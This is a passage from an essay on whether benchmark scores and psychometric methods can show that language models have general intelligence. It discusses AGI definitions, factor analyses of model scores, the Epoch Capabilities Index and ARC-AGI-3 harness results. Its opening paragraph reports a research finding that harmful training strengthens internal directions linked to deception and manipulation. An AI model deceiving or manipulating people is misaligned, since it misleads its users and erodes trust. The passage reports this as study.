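But this reply may apply to the assistant as well as the villain. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful training suppresses directions linked to the model's identity as an assistant and strengthens those linked to deception and manipulation. This suggests that the assistant is also a character the model represents. If everything a model does is the behaviour of some character, calling agreeableness "only a character's" trait doesn't distinguish a temporary role from the way the model behaves with users every day.

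The assistant might differ from the other characters a model plays in how much it persists. Researchers could check this by tracking the assistant's directions while the model plays the weary nurse or the ruthless lawyer, to see whether those directions still shape what the characters do.

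## What the dispute means for claims about general intelligence

The claim that a model has general intelligence is the last step in inferring a trait from a score. Whether a conservative can accept that claim depends on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) means. Enough fair comparisons with people could establish that a model has AGI if the term means a level of performance, but if it means a capacity that produces the performance, high scores are only evidence for it.

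### Performance or capacity

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. To check this, we would compare systems with human workers, job by job, without deciding whether the systems understand the work. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) review nine definitions, including this one, and adopt the principle that a definition of AGI should not depend on how a system works. They argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects on the world.

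"Levels of AGI" grades AI systems by their performance and by whether they are narrow or general. The performance levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better), "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults), "exceptional" (at least the 99th) and "superhuman". AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman and narrow, while ChatGPT was emerging and general as of September 2023. A competent AGI would match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and no public system did so at that time.

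Conservatives already collect evidence of how well systems perform, but they would need an agreed list of tasks, because a system might match skilled adults on 60% of one list and 40% of another. The split between narrow and general AI is also crude. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to it and proposed five levels of generality. For Morris and colleagues, a record of scores is not enough. A general system must also be able to learn new skills, and it counts as AGI if it *could* do the tasks, even if nobody uses it for them. These claims are about situations nobody has tried, so a conservative has to accept that the system has dispositions, but not that they are psychological.

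The AI researcher François Chollet rejects performance as the measure. As Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarises the argument, benchmarks measure skill, and developers can buy skill with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Very roughly, for tasks that the system learns to do,

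$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average of } \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising to the task}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10,000. They would score the same on a test at the end, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, provided that both started with the same knowledge. This condition is hard to check for language models. A model may learn a game in 10 practice games because it was trained on text about thousands of similar games, and outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training text to find out.

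In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as matching a well-educated adult, which sounds like a performance standard, but they test for it through a list of underlying abilities that psychologists attribute to people. Their position lies between purely performance-based definitions and Searle's "strong AI", a computer that literally understands. Morris and colleagues set strong AI aside as impractical because scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine.

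| Definition | Evidence it needs | Position it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Comparisons with workers over a fair sample of jobs | Conservative |
| Morris and colleagues: matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Comparisons over an agreed list of tasks, including learning new ones | Conservative, with a forecast about untried tasks |
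| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Tests of ten human abilities, and evidence that they measure the same abilities in machines | Conservative for the scores, radical for the abilities |
| Chollet: acquires new skills efficiently | Learning curves on unfamiliar tasks, and an estimate of relevant earlier experience | Radical |
| Searle's strong AI: literally understands | Evidence about inner processes and perhaps consciousness | Radical, but behaviour alone is never enough |

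None of these definitions mentions personality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, treats what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, separately from what it can do. So a system could be an AGI without being agreeable or disagreeable, and the failure of personality questionnaires is not evidence against AGI.

### The sparks of 2023

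The best-known early claim about general intelligence came from Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had access to an early version of GPT-4. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), they started from a definition endorsed by 52 psychologists in 1994, which describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. Because they worried that GPT-4 had seen the standard benchmarks in training, they made up new tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, and asked follow-up questions about its answers.

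For one task in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that produces diagrams from code. The drawing was crude but recognisable. To check that GPT-4 hadn't just reproduced someone else's code, the researchers removed the part that drew the horn and asked the model to add one. It put the horn in the right place.

Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that this approach was somewhat subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. They also reported serious weaknesses. GPT-4 invented facts, planned badly when it had to produce an answer in one pass, and could not keep learning from experience, an ability included in their own definition of intelligence. They called it an early, still incomplete version of an AGI and said they could not explain how it worked.

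Inventing tasks was a good way to reduce the risk of memorised answers. But without a human comparison group or a pool of tasks fixed in advance, nobody can say how GPT-4 compared with people overall, so the study doesn't provide even the evidence a conservative would ask for. Its radical conclusion also faces Grzankowski's objection that the evidence was entirely behavioural. Few people now doubt that models can do most of what impressed the Microsoft team, but the disagreement about intelligence continues.

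### Is human-level intelligence already here?

In February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current large language models have general intelligence. They use the common idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson reports for the University of California that they require breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either, and they do not require a human-like mechanism.

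They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as performing at gold-medal level in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which almost no one achieves. In their view, leading models have reached the first two.

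Their main premise is that we should judge models by the same kind of evidence we accept from people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that with other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". We go by conversation and problem-solving. They think models now do more of both than we demand of a person, and that asking for further evidence would be a double standard.

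In the discussion on that page, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replies, much as Grzankowski does, that the standards should differ because our background knowledge differs. A quick look is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit and that some of it might be on the shelf. Similarly, we know that a person's answers come from a brain like ours and a model's do not. In reply to another commenter, Maudlin said that no performance, however good, could persuade him by itself.

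Maudlin is right that background knowledge matters, and using it is not a double standard. But how much it matters depends on how hard the behaviour is to fake. You can tell a wax apple from a real one by tasting it, even if a quick look isn't enough. Maudlin's flat "no" rests on the example of an enormous lookup table like Blockhead, but that example doesn't show that behaviour is poor evidence about machines we can actually build.

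Other critics think the argument changes its subject. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that it shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but then call it biased to require a body, although people need bodies for some cognitive tasks. Chen and colleagues argue that we would credit a disembodied alien communicating by radio with intelligence. Story agrees but says the alien would still not be an AGI by their definition.

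Will Conner suggests that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues concede that models don't set themselves goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when consulted. Conner thinks this argument is far too quick. The comparison at least makes the choice of definition clear, because an oracle could answer every question correctly without ever showing initiative. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems", which would exclude such an oracle.

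The exchange about learning shows most clearly that the argument depends on how intelligence is defined. Critics object that children learn concepts from a few examples, while models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. They do play equally well, but most of us would say that the faster learner had more talent for chess. The reply succeeds if AGI is defined by performance, but it concedes the critics' point if intelligence is efficiency at learning, as Chollet defines it.

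Commenters in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* raise two further problems. One asks what exactly has the intelligence, since the distinction between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may reflect product names rather than a natural boundary. Another thinks the comparison with people is unfair because models use far more data and energy, and likens it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. The second objection is again about efficiency, which a definition of intelligence based on performance can ignore.

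In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues have weakened the original meaning of AGI, which emphasised flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In one study they cite, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, whereas models tended to answer confidently.

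This is a good objection to a test that records only verdicts. However, a difference in confidence is also a difference in behaviour, so a better test would have detected it without any theory about statistical approximation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for given inputs of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Low returns may mean that the systems lack general ability or that firms are slow to reorganise, which is why Morris and colleagues treat ability and deployment separately.

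### Scoring models on human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues try to replace argument over examples with a score. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built up over a century by studying which test scores go together. From it they take ten broad abilities and give each a maximum of 10 points, so that 100% means AGI:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
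|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are old now, but their scores on individual abilities are more informative than their totals. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, so it could solve a hard problem with a user and retain nothing from it in the next conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide such gaps with "capability contortions". For instance, a very long prompt can substitute for long-term memory, but this is expensive and doesn't scale to weeks of work.

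The total depends heavily on how we combine the abilities. Without vision, hearing and speed, GPT-5 would score 44 out of 70, or 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. If we took that literally and scored each model by its weakest ability, both would get zero, and the progress from 27% to 57% would disappear. They acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable and that a system with 90% overall but no memory storage would be badly impaired. They recommend reporting the whole profile.

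Hendrycks and colleagues say they are investigating whether models have the same underlying abilities as people, which is a radical aim. But psychologists derived the ten abilities from differences between people, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that validation on humans can't tell us whether the adapted items measure the same property in machines. For example, mathematics and reasoning may be separate abilities in people but rely on a single shared mechanism in a model, or on five different ones.

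Burnell and colleagues avoid part of this problem by concentrating on what a system does rather than how it does it. They also divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, but they propose to test each one with private tasks and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. A conservative could accept such a profile, except perhaps for its labels, because calling a set of tasks "attention" assumes that they isolate attention in a machine. Burnell and colleagues list this assumption among the main sources of uncertainty.

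### The general factor in model scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, a single latent variable that influences all the scores. It typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether it is a real cause, such as the efficiency of the brain, or only a summary of many overlapping abilities.

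Krakauer looked for the same pattern in language models, treating each model as one test-taker. He collected published results for 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than a single factor does in people.

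Scale alone could produce that. Imagine five models that differ in how much computing power their developers spent on training:

| Model | Relative computing power | Mathematics | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 24 | 17 | 21 |
| B | 10 | 33 | 41 | 31 |
| C | 100 | 46 | 50 | 56 |
| D | 1,000 | 63 | 59 | 61 |
| E | 10,000 | 84 | 83 | 81 |

In this example, each tenfold increase in computing power adds 15 points to every test, and the remaining variation on each test is unrelated to that on the others. Every pair of tests still correlates at about 0.97, and a single factor accounts for 98% of the variation. If we subtract the 15-point steps, all the correlations fall to zero. The "general factor" is the training budget, and three unrelated mechanisms could produce it as long as more training improves each of them.

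Krakauer made a similar correction for release date, since later models tend to be better at everything. The factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so improvement over time explains only part of it. But release date is an imperfect substitute for scale, because companies release small models alongside large ones. Models also learn from overlapping text. Ilić and Gignac's larger study of 591 models found a factor that explained about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call this factor general achievement rather than intelligence.

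Krakauer also reports that most of the remaining correlations are negative once he removes the general factor, and he takes this as a sign of specialised abilities. The negative correlations are partly a mathematical result of removing the factor. When five tests depend almost equally on a factor, what remains after removing it must roughly cancel out across the tests, which forces the average correlation to about $-1/(5-1) = -0.25$, close to the −0.24 he found. The exceptions are more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, so there may be two narrower groups of skills.

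He also argues that claims about approaching AGI should be claims about this pattern of correlations. He finds the factor weaker among recent reasoning models, where it explains 64% of the variation, although that figure comes from only four models. Even a firm result would be a strange test of AGI. If every model scored 100% on every test, there would be no variation for a factor to explain, yet all of them might count as AGI if it were defined by performance. A group of very weak models could have a factor that explains almost all the variation in their scores. As with extraversion, a factor that describes differences between test-takers need not exist inside any one of them.

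### What a single index can measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses correlations of this kind for a practical purpose. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks by estimating a capability $C_m$ for each model, and a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark. In outline, the expected score is

$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

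Epoch AI puts GPT-4's capability at 125.8 and GPT-5's at 150 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and GPT-6 Astra's at 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, we would expect the three models to score about 8%, 50% and 85%. Because the scale links easy benchmarks to hard ones, Epoch can compare models released years apart, even after the newer ones have reached the top of the old tests.

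A conservative can use these results to summarize performance compactly and predict missing scores. They are weaker evidence for a single inner ability, because the formula gives each model one number by assumption. It would do so even if a model's coding skill and medical knowledge had nothing in common except the training budget. Researchers can check how far the formula's predictions are from particular scores, but even a close fit wouldn't identify the cause.

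Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, asks what would justify inferring a capability such as reasoning from benchmark scores. He compares three accounts of validity. The causal account, which Borsboom and colleagues defend, requires that the capability exists and causes the scores. The inferential account requires that the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the scores. Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, on which a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour. He argues that this account assumes less about what exists than the causal account and gives the construct more substance than the inferential account.

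If the Epoch index measures general ability, models that score higher on it should learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves and need fewer corrections during a long project, even when neither task contributed to the index. Researchers could test these predictions without first finding a cause inside the model. If many of the predictions came true, a radical would have a good case that the index measures a construct. That construct might not be human intelligence, since its relations to other traits and behaviour could differ between models and people. A conservative could still use the same results purely for forecasting.

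### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to what Chollet wants to measure. A system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar interactive games by playing them. People can solve all the games, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%.

Six months later, the foundation published two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation considers the first score the fair one for comparing models. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, but the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

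A conservative can report both scores, as long as they name the harness used for each. It is harder to say whether Astra matches people. People use their own memory when they play the games, and nobody would remove it to make the test fair. OpenAI's harness might only give Astra something comparable, or it might do part of the work that the games are supposed to test. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including their built-in tools, but admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. On their approach, 99.9% is a proper result for a system, though Hendrycks and colleagues might well regard Astra's use of the harness as a capability contortion.

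The 37-point gap is awkward for radicals who locate intelligence in the model itself, because changing the surrounding software produced it. They can answer that the standard harness kept the model from showing a competence it already had, as the container kept the dogs from showing that they could track a treat. Researchers could investigate this by giving the same harness to several weaker models. If it raised all of them to a similar level, the harness would probably be supplying much of the ability. If only Astra improved greatly, that would suggest that the harness lets Astra use an ability the others lack.

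The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is a problem for sceptics too. If models could only repeat what they had read, we wouldn't expect them to do this well at games whose rules they have to discover. But the score doesn't show that the models learn efficiently in Chollet's full sense. Once a test is public, developers can train on large numbers of similar games, and keeping the test games private doesn't prevent this. A model might then learn a new game quickly because it has had a great deal of relevant practice, and under his formula that practice counts against it.

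### What rising scores can refute

Some sceptics make forecasts that later results can refute. In 2026, one commenter at Leiter Reports wrote that there was no reason to expect language models to produce original proofs. Another pointed to AI-generated solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The researchers involved thought the right expert could have solved the problems easily, and suspected that people had already found some of the solutions but not published them. But solving even easy open problems is evidence against the claim that models can't produce original proofs at all. Similarly, anyone who took the first ARC-AGI-3 scores as a lasting limit on language models was proved wrong within six months.

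Other sceptical claims are about what produces a model's performance. A sceptic who says that a model lacks general intelligence hasn't predicted any particular score unless they also say which tasks require it. If they say beforehand that only a system with general intelligence could master unfamiliar games, a high score is strong evidence against them. To decide afterwards that the games never required it, they need a better reason than the score. Maudlin avoids this problem because he never treated output as sufficient for general intelligence, but for the same reason his position doesn't predict what models will be unable to do.

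A rising index supports the radical view only if radicals, too, can say what pattern of results would have counted against a general ability. One such pattern would be large gains on the benchmarks that developers train for, with little improvement on unfamiliar tasks.

Doubts about whether a model is intelligent don't make its abilities less real. A chess program can beat a grandmaster whether or not it understands chess. If a model finds a serious flaw in a bank's software, the bank has to fix the flaw, even if nobody would call the model's process thinking. Before relying on the model to detect fraud, though, the bank would need to test it on that task or have good evidence that both tasks draw on the same ability.
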